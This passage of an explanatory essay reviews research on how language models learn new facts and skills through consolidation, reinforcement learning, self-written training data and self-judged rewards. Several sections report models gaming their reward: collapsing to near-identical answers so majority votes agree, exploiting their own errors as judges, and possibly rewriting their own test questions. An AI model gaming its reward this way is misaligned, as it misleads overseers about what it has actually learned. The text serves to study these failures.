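A model that keeps learning has to store each conclusion without losing the earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats. The other gave 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences in particular situations.

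After training on all twenty facts, the model trained on repetition answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46% correctly. Repetition also left the model less able to use a fact it had just learned. For example, when asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, it might correctly state the melting point but never conclude that the container would melt. Training on varied rewordings and recall questions fixed most of this, even without worked examples of how to apply the fact.

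O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether a model's memory of a fact depends on how it learned the fact or on what it learns afterwards. They taught a model one fact and then ten more. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts were repetitive, and 44% to 48% when they were varied. The way it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Narrow training seems to disrupt what a model has already learned.

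However, later training had mostly impaired the model's ability to use the forgotten facts rather than erasing them. Learning a fact raises the log-probability of a sentence that states it. When a repetitively trained model could no longer answer any questions about a fact, about 69% of that rise typically remained.

This is somewhat encouraging for consolidation, which naturally produces varied examples. But even the better model got more than half the questions about earlier facts wrong after learning only twenty facts. Distilled models did worse in this experiment, answering 13% to 31% correctly depending on the version, although the model they were trained to copy had the relevant fact in its prompt.

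### Replacing outdated facts

Keeping old knowledge is also a problem when that knowledge is wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3 8B. One test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. The researchers updated the model in three rounds and scored its answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones.

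In this study, self-distillation pulled the model toward its previous answers as it learned new ones. The model had trouble learning the changes, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Two methods that compress documents hardly affected the model's knowledge. Rewriting the model's prompt, with the weights fixed, captured the most changes but also made answers about unchanged facts worse. Among the methods that changed all the weights, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO did best.

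Part of this pattern came from poor data, because many Wikipedia edits change only formatting. An appendix reports a repeat of the test with cleaned data and a score that gave partial credit. Self-distillation no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but neither it nor ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the changed ones. GRPO and a method that trains on comparisons between the model's better and worse answers both reached about 0.22 in the last round. The untrained model scored 0.17, so even the best methods taught it little.

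The training was light, with about 16 updates per round and one pass through the data, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used 24 examples per fact in their better condition. The results are therefore stronger evidence that brief training won't replace an outdated fact than that these methods never could. When the model learned three unrelated tasks in a row, self-distillation was the only method that left it at or above its starting level on all three. A pull toward old answers protects outdated beliefs along with skills that are still useful.

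### Errors and leftover beliefs

Suppose the model reasons that tavrium dissolves only in acid, that milk is hardly acidic, and that a tavrium milk jug is therefore safe. Anyone who reads the chat can question the second step, since milk becomes more acidic as it sours. If developers train the model on the conclusion alone, it may assert that tavrium jugs are safe without giving any reasoning for a user to check. Further rounds of reasoning could then build on the mistake. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make it worse in general, which is known as model collapse, although Lampinen and colleagues found that adding inferences to the original data consistently helped.

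A correct update can also leave the model inconsistent. If its earlier training data praised tavrium baby spoons, a model that has learned "tavrium is toxic" may still recommend the spoons to a parent who doesn't mention safety. Deductive Closure Training could correct this only if the model happened to generate the claim about spoons while looking for contradictions. No training set can cover everything a belief implies. People hold inconsistent beliefs too, but they can often notice a conflict when it comes up and resolve it then.

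### Why companies keep the weights fixed

According to Behrouz and colleagues, retraining a model on an expanded dataset is effective but too expensive to do often, while cheaper updates tend to cause forgetting when repeated. Companies also usually serve many people from the same weights, so if a model trained on every chat, one user's mistake or private information could turn up in another user's answers. Separate weights for each user would avoid this but would cost more to store and run, though small adapters like those of Charakorn and colleagues would reduce the expense. A company would also have to keep testing the model, because each update would change the weights it had already tested.

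Putting a note in the context often works better than training. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the original model's prompt, 91% of its answers were acceptable under their looser grading, which gave credit for stating the fact without fully answering the question. A company that can store a sentence in a database and retrieve it has little reason to risk changing the weights. Training becomes more attractive when the software can't identify which note to retrieve, or when the model has learned too much to fit in its context.

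### Conclusions and concepts

If a model learns about Zorvathine from varied rewordings and can then work out in a new chat what happens to a Zorvathine container, it has made a lasting revision in the sense used here. When the training data comes from the model's own inferences, as in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, reasoning has helped produce the change. Consolidation can therefore give a model conclusions it can use, at least for a while and when the training data is varied enough.

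The evidence that such training can install new concepts is much weaker, because most of the concepts in these experiments are close to familiar ones. Gruds are dogs under another name, Zorvathine is a metal with one strange property, and addiplication combines addition with multiplication. The closest to a new concept is the "derivatoid", a made-up transformation of mathematical expressions that Lampinen and colleagues also tried to teach. One of its rules changes 3*x*² into 5*x*⁴ by adding the exponent to the number in front and then raising the exponent by two.

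Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each answer began with a remark about the kind of expression involved, such as an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function. These remarks came from a program the researchers wrote. Remarks from a language model did not bring the same improvement, though the researchers had not refined the prompt for them. The program's remarks did not bring it either when they came after the answer. The remarks may have helped mainly because the model wrote them before answering, which would be ordinary chain of thought and not evidence of a new concept in the weights.

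Any single round of this training is also limited to inferences the model managed to draw in context, which is probably why the category holdout stayed hard. If Byrnes is right that a model can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context, it can't write good explanations of linear algebra to train on.

Several rounds might do better. A model could read a textbook's chapter on vectors, write out what it understood, and train on that before starting the chapter on matrices, so that it no longer came to the second chapter with "fresh eyes". None of these experiments tests this, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses a suitable measure, forward transfer. For each stage after the first, it subtracts the original model's accuracy on that stage from the model's accuracy just before training on it, then averages the differences. The tasks in that study were mostly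 unrelated skills, changing facts and company reports from successive years, so later stages did not build on concepts from earlier ones the way chapters in a textbook do. If training on the chapter about vectors made the model better at understanding matrices before it had trained on them, consolidation would be doing some of what weeks of study do for Byrnes's student.

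## What does the reward change in a model?

In consolidation, a model learns to reproduce text that somebody has selected, while in reinforcement learning it learns from scores on its own answers. Although the second looks more like learning from one's own reasoning, the score applies to what the model writes, not to the concepts it used, and training can only score answers the model produces.

### From a score to new weights

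In its simplest form, the update is

Δθ = η × *A* × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ).

Here *x* is a question, *y* is an answer the model wrote, and θ is the model's weights. *p*(*y* | *x*; θ) is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer to the question. The last factor, the gradient, is how fast the logarithm of this probability changes as each weight increases. Adding the gradient to the weights therefore makes the answer more likely, and subtracting it makes the answer less likely.

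The advantage, *A*, determines which of these happens and how strongly. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by how much the rewards vary. The step size η sets how far the weights move.

The update in the Alice and Bob example has the same form. Its gradient was (target − probability) × activation, and *A* was always 1 because the training sentence was always right. Reinforcement learning amounts to training a model on its own answers, with the update from each answer multiplied by *A*, which can be negative.

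The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and in this simple form of the update every token gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless digression, the update reinforces the digression too. It takes many samples to distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't.

The formula does not refer to concepts. Suppose the question is whether to keep lemon juice in a tavrium jug, and the right answer is no. In one attempt the model says no because acid dissolves tavrium, and in another because it wrongly believes that juice is unsafe in any metal jug. Both answers earn the full reward, so the update strengthens whatever in the weights produced each one. Training will favor the true belief only if it also includes questions where the two beliefs lead to different answers, such as whether to keep lemon juice in a steel jug.

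A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding only final answers does not ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer, or that a reader can use it to check the answer. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a model has revised a concept it mentions in its reasoning.

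Rewards can still lead to new concepts. AlphaZero began with random play and had only the rules, a search procedure and the results of its own games. McGrath and colleagues (2022) probed its network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* and found that it had learned to represent many concepts that human players use, including threats of checkmate. But AlphaZero had an advantage over a language model facing a hard proof. Because it always played an opponent of its own strength, it won some games even when it played terribly, and it could learn from the difference between its wins and losses.

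### Answers that never appear

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.125. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure, so the update makes the success considerably more likely and the failures slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

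If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of eight contains a success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

At a 0.1% success rate, a developer would need about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to expect one success. In the last row, they would need about a million attempts. An idea that the model has practically no chance of writing down will never earn a reward, however good it is, so the reward cannot directly make it more likely. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the model gets no reward to learn from on the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

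Failures can still be useful under some methods. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and trained only on groups in which all eight attempts had failed. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model could solve a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the original model could. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of alternatives, but mostly those that were already fairly likely, so this is a poor way to reach an idea that the model hardly ever produces.

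Training on easier problems may help a model solve a hard problem it always fails, because the training may change weights that the hard problem also depends on. Developers could also put part of the idea in the prompt so that some attempts succeed and can be reinforced, but then part of the new idea would come from the developers.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

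If a test has two problems and the original model solves each in 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If the trained model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other, pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The model has become much more useful, even though it can no longer solve one of the problems.

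Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

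A model given many attempts at a problem can solve it by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 out of 25, at least one solution was properly reasoned. The results showed the same pattern on code, where guessing is almost impossible because a program has to pass a set of tests.

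They concluded that the original model could already produce the trained model's solutions. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, improved results no matter how many attempts the model was given. The update rule may explain this, because a stronger model's solutions can contain steps that the model being trained would almost never write itself.

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected problems that the original models could not solve in 1,024 attempts, and found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved only modestly more of them. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions did much better, but their training also differed in other ways.

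Chen and colleagues argue that pass@256 is a misleading test of whether training adds anything. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, because 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

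During the same training, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when the model has gained something. Some problems will also seem newly solvable just by chance, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. The experiment with all-failed groups is stronger evidence of a real gain because the total rose.

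The largest experiment of this kind had similar results. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with a trillion weights, without any human-written solutions. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first period "discovery" and the second "sharpening". "Discovery" may be too strong, since they also describe the new reasoning patterns as dormant in the original model, which seldom wrote out its steps. Even so, it matters in practice when training lets a model solve a problem it had failed in 1,024 attempts.

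In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked changes inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many patterns, few of which are active at once. They fitted one set of patterns to the model before, during and after training so that they could follow each pattern over time. The changes were small and mostly in the late layers. Training strengthened patterns for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and new steps, and weakened some patterns for the things a problem was about.

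Adding the strengthened patterns to the original model's activations raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But this score counted only answers in a particular format. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so the early gain came mainly from formatting answers correctly. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like better reasoning.

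In another model, researchers found 29 school-level problems that it seemed to solve only after training, but the original model had solved each of them within 64 attempts. These problems were easy, so the result is only weak evidence about hard ones.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after RL training. They had the original model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, they used the trained model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, by itself raised accuracy to 13.2%.

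Training evidently didn't have to change how the model writes most of a solution, but a few choices can matter a great deal because the rest of the solution builds on them. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices, so the trained model must have learned something about when to change direction.

### Combining skills

In problems with several steps, a new ability is hard to distinguish from a more reliable one. Suppose a model gets each of three steps right 10% of the time, independently, and so solves the whole problem once in a thousand attempts. If training on single steps raises each to 50%, the model solves the whole problem 12.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 66%. With ten steps, the same training raises the chance of solving the problem from one in ten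 billion to about one in a thousand. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve problems it would almost never have solved before.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that reinforcement learning builds new lines of reasoning out of smaller tasks that the model can already solve. This argument assumes that the model tries to combine the steps, which it often fails to do. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored over 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

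Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this more cleanly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 24 invented functions that alter strings of letters. A model first learned what each function does, then had to apply several in a row. They concluded that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same functions and leaves their definitions out of the prompt, so the model has to recall each one as well as combine them.

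*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result for a kind of modular arithmetic. Its models could already do the separate parts. Reinforcement learning helped models that had also seen worked examples combining two parts to solve problems with three to five, but it did not improve models that had seen no combined examples.

The studies may disagree because their models differed in how often they combined skills successfully before the rewards began. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. A warm-up on combined examples raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with the whole procedure using half as many training tokens. The calculation with groups of eight would predict this result. The separate skills matter too. In *Atomic Skills are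 the Prerequisite* (2025), models learned to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt only if they could already use each kind separately.

Once a model can sometimes combine skills, the gains from training can extend to problems it was not trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights got 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on separate problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The trained models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange them in ways they had not practiced, although some arrangements remained difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement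 Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills helps only weakly with combined tasks.

The 2026 work makes it hard to claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its original range, but short runs mostly make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. None of these experiments shows a language model gaining a concept it could not have built from what it already had. But a new combination of old parts can still be a revision, as it is when children learn the concept of number.

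### Rewarding a model for learning well

In most reinforcement learning, the reward depends on an answer. In SEAL, it depends on how much better the model gets after training on something it wrote. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call such a piece of writing a self-edit. When the task is to learn a passage of text, the self-edit is a list of the passage's implications. The system has an inner loop that trains on the self-edit and an outer loop that improves the writing of self-edits:

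1. Take a passage *C* and a set of questions about it with known answers.
2. Have the model, with weights θ, read *C* and write a self-edit.
3. Inner update: fine-tune the model on the self-edit, which gives new weights θ′.
4. Have the model with weights θ′ answer the questions without seeing *C*, and compute the reward from its accuracy.
5. Outer update: go back to θ and change it so that self-edits with a high reward become more likely. Then repeat with another passage.

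The outer update is the policy gradient, with the reward applied to the self-edit. GRPO was unstable here, so Zweiger and colleagues used a simpler method. They generated five self-edits for each of 50 passages, kept the one that worked best for each passage, and fine-tuned the model on those 50 self-edits. They did this twice, then tested the model on new passages.

| What Qwen2.5 7B trained on | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
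|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before any reward | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Much of the improvement came from writing implications, even without the reward, as in the consolidation experiments. The reward added another 7.3 percentage points when the model learned one passage at a time and 2.8 when it learned 200 at once. It also let a small model write its own training data, which worked slightly better than data from the much stronger GPT-4.1.

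The researchers also tried SEAL on puzzles from ARC, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids. For each self-edit, the model chose from a list of ways to vary the examples and set some options for the fine-tuning. After training with the reward, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20% before. However, the researchers tested only eight puzzles, which they had picked knowing the model could solve them with the right settings.

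The reward is slow to compute because every self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas checking a mathematics answer takes almost no time. With three training runs per self-edit, one round took 750 runs and about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The reward did not discourage this forgetting because it measured performance only on the newest passage.

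SEAL is the clearest case of a reward governing revision, because it directly rewards a model for writing text that changes it usefully. But most of the questions were about facts stated in the passages, and the model could already understand those facts when the passages were in context. The results therefore show that a model can learn to write better study notes, but not that it can form new concepts from them. Rewarding conceptual revision would require questions like those about glazes and can linings, which share a principle with the tavrium passage but none of its wording.

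### Data, reward and update rule

A system that improves itself could alter its training data, its reward or its update rule. It learns from the data, such as SEAL's implications. The reward determines what counts as success. The update rule determines how the weights change, given the data and the reward.

The model in SEAL mainly changes its training data. On the ARC puzzles, it also sets the step size, the number of passes through the data, and whether to train on every token or only the answers. These settings adjust the update rule without replacing it. The model does not control the reward, which comes from questions and answers that people wrote.

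A fixed reward can expose mistakes in the rest of the process. If SEAL's model writes a misleading self-edit or picks a bad step size, the updated model does worse on the questions, and the outer loop discards that self-edit. If the system could also rewrite the questions, it might get a higher score while learning less. Letting a model supply its own reward therefore raises the separate problem of whether its judgments are good enough to learn from.

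People normally design update rules by hand, but a network can learn one. In *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (2023), Nathan Hu and colleagues trained a small model to set how much each token counts when a larger model learns from a document. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a network that changes its own weights as it processes its input.

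In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues trained many game-playing programs in a range of environments, while an outer process adjusted the programs' shared update rule to increase the reward they earned. The resulting rule beat the existing hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it also did well on games that weren't used to develop it. These programs were not language models, and people chose the games and the scoring.

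## Can a model judge its own improvements?

A system that trains itself without people needs a signal that shows which changes to keep. In SEAL, the signal came from questions and answers that people had written about each passage. For subjects without such questions, a system would have to get the signal from a procedure that checks its work or from its own judgment.

### Signals from strongest to weakest

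*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals by reliability, with formal verifiers at the top. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. A system can therefore train on accepted proofs indefinitely without learning from an invalid one. However, the checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended.

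A test suite compares a program's outputs with the correct ones on only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. If the only test of a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. Models can also write the tests, and *Veritas* (2026) describes software that helps them do this. On one benchmark, the software's verdicts had an agreement score of 0.79 with the official ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its mistakes were mainly rejections of correct solutions.

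Trained judges, models that score other models' answers, are less reliable than tests. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, they agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favor long answers, answers in certain positions, and answers like their own. If a model is trained hard enough to get high scores from a judge, the real quality of its answers first rises and then falls.

The weakest signals come from the model being trained. One is agreement, or how often its separate attempts at a question reach the same answer. Another is confidence, or how much probability it gives to what it writes. The survey ranks both lowest. In experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 2026), agreement held up longer than most measures of confidence, though one of those lasted about as long.

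The weaker signals apply to more tasks. For example, any model can report its confidence in a poem, but no proof checker can verify one. Chen and colleagues observe that systems with stronger signals have improved more, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The pattern may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 31 depended on a machine-checkable target.

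The survey also describes an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, so the models were mostly rephrasing. The amount rose again after a single outside check in the third round.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

Most people need many attempts to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each exactly once, but anyone can check the solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), with three short calculations. In a similar example from He and colleagues, finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points. In such cases, a model that usually fails to produce the right answer might still recognize it.

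For other questions, checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing one. To check the claim that Hay was born in Showing, for example, a model needs to know where Hay was born.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines a measure of this difference, the generation-verification gap. A judge scores a model's answers, and those it prefers get more weight. The gap is the average quality of the answers after this reweighting minus the average before. If the gap is positive, training on the preferred answers could improve the model.

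Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right. The judge accepts 32 of these, along with 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 44 accepted answers, 73% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 33 percentage points. Now suppose we train the model until it writes only answers like the accepted ones, so that 73% of its answers are right.

The result of the next round depends on why the judge accepted those 12 wrong answers. If its errors were random, it will probably reject most of those answers next time. Accepting 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, as before, would raise accuracy to 91%. But if the judge has a misconception that makes those answers look right, it will accept them again. It would then accept everything, so the gap would be zero and improvement would stop with 27% of the answers still wrong.

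A model that judges its own answers is especially likely to have this problem, because whatever led it to write a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that the model has no errors left to correct or that it can't detect the ones that remain.

### Training on a majority vote

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without the answers. The model attempted each question 64 times, and they treated its most common final answer as correct. Attempts that matched this answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. They then applied the usual policy-gradient update.

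Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started only slightly above that, so its votes contained little information about which answers were correct.

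In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) ran majority-vote training on seven models and five benchmarks and found an average gain of 20.4 percentage points. They point out that the vote discards a correct answer whenever most of the model's attempts agree on a wrong one.

Simple probability explains why voting works for some questions and fails for others. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right 60% of the time. The majority of 5 attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 65 attempts about 95%. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and about 5%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general bound for two answers. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority of *m* votes differs from the model's more likely answer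 is at most exp(−2*m*(*p* − ½)²). More votes therefore make the majority more likely to match that answer, which is wrong when *p* is below one half. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote.

Zuo and colleagues found that the trained models could beat the original model's majority vote, because each update changes the model and later votes can be better than earlier ones. But when a model's most common answers are already right, training mainly has to make it give them more reliably. The results resemble the rise in single-attempt accuracy that Yue and colleagues found with ordinary rewards, and they aren't evidence of new concepts.

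### Learning to agree with itself

The gains may not last if training continues. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on other tests peaked at about double its starting level. For two of the sets, this peak matched the best results from training on the real answers.

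On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question, which earns a perfect reward because all the attempts agree. Training on the real answers instead continued to improve the model past this point.

He and colleagues show mathematically why voting strengthens whatever answer is already most common. If a share *p* of the attempts give the majority answer, the update pushes that share toward

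*p*·*e*^(1/β) ÷ (*p*·*e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If *e*^(1/β) is 2, a share of 40% moves toward 57%, then 73%, then 84%, and exceeds 99% within ten full updates. Real training steps go only part of the way each time. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, in which the model's likeliest answer approaches a probability of 1 whether it is true or false.

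Using a small model's confidence as its reward, He and colleagues trained it on single problems. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

They also compared five self-given rewards on about 17,000 problems and tried many training settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

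Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns nothing more from a question once all its attempts agree. With 30 questions, training soon stops in effect, but with thousands of new questions it keeps pushing the model towards consistent answers, which the model can easily produce by giving the same answer to everything.

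He and colleagues improved a model by self-training it on 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. The model became surer of its wrong answers to those problems but did better on two separate tests. The benefit of self-training can evidently come from something other than learning the right answers, which makes it harder to interpret. Part of it may come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

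Several remedies delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training at the right time by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. They also kept training stable by taking all the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained, and by using only the easiest third of the problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside tool that can overrule a popular wrong answer before the next round of training reinforces it. Known answers and outside tools provide a stronger signal than the model's own votes, while the other two remedies mainly limit how far the model can drift.

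A model can also check its answers instead of counting them. He and colleagues had models solve arithmetic puzzles like the one above and then judge whether their own solutions reached the target. Early in training, the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, and its rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true score rose throughout. For a model that had already learned to follow instructions, that score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. This is encouraging, but the puzzles are about the easiest case for a judge, because each check takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

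A reliable verifier doesn't guarantee stable training either. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a study by Lin in which models trained on code with a correct pass-or-fail reward improved and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero. The survey also describes a more hopeful case, in which an automated system trained a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks. The system's development score was reaching new highs while an external score stayed the same. The system could detect this only because it had the external score, and it began to count high development scores against a candidate.

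### What a model can't learn from its own output

There is also a general argument that a closed system can't learn about the world. In information theory, the mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits that *B* provides about *A*. Let *W* be the state of the world, θ the model's weights, and θ′ its weights after training on text it wrote itself. If everything in that training, including the judge, depends on the world only through θ, then

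*I*(*W*; θ′) ≤ *I*(*W*; θ).

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model's new weights can't contain more information about the world than its old ones did, however cleverly it writes, selects and trains on its own text. According to Chen and colleagues, Hector Zenil goes further and argues that a system will degenerate if the share of outside signal in its training falls toward zero.

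The inequality counts information as available no matter how much work it takes to extract, the same idealization that produced the scandal of deduction. In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead measure the information that an observer with limited abilities can use, and show that computation can increase it. For example, decrypting a message gives ordinary readers a great deal of information that an ideal observer could already have extracted from the encrypted text.

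The two arguments can be applied to a theorem. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Suppose a model knows the axioms for groups but has never seen the theorem that if every operation in a group undoes itself, the order of the operations doesn't matter. To prove it, let *a* and *b* be any two operations in such a group. Their combination *ab* is also in the group, so it undoes itself, which means *abab* cancels out. Adding an *a* in front and a *b* behind gives *aababb*, which equals *ab* because the *abab* in the middle cancels. But *aa* and *bb* also cancel, so *aababb* equals *ba* too, and therefore *ab* = *ba*.

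An ideal observer who knows the axioms already knows every theorem that follows from them. A language model may not be able to use one of these theorems, but training on its proof and consequences could let the model use it in a single forward pass. A proof checker could confirm the proof without any data from the world. The data processing inequality holds here, but it doesn't prevent any improvement we care about.

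Physicists don't know the mass of the lightest neutrino. They have measured the differences between the squares of the neutrino masses, but they have only upper limits for the masses themselves, and established theory allows a range of values. A model could give the same value in all 64 of its attempts, and training could make it very confident in that value, but this agreement would not be evidence that the value was right unless the training data already determined it. Otherwise, the model would need a measurement, and a system that took one would no longer be closed.

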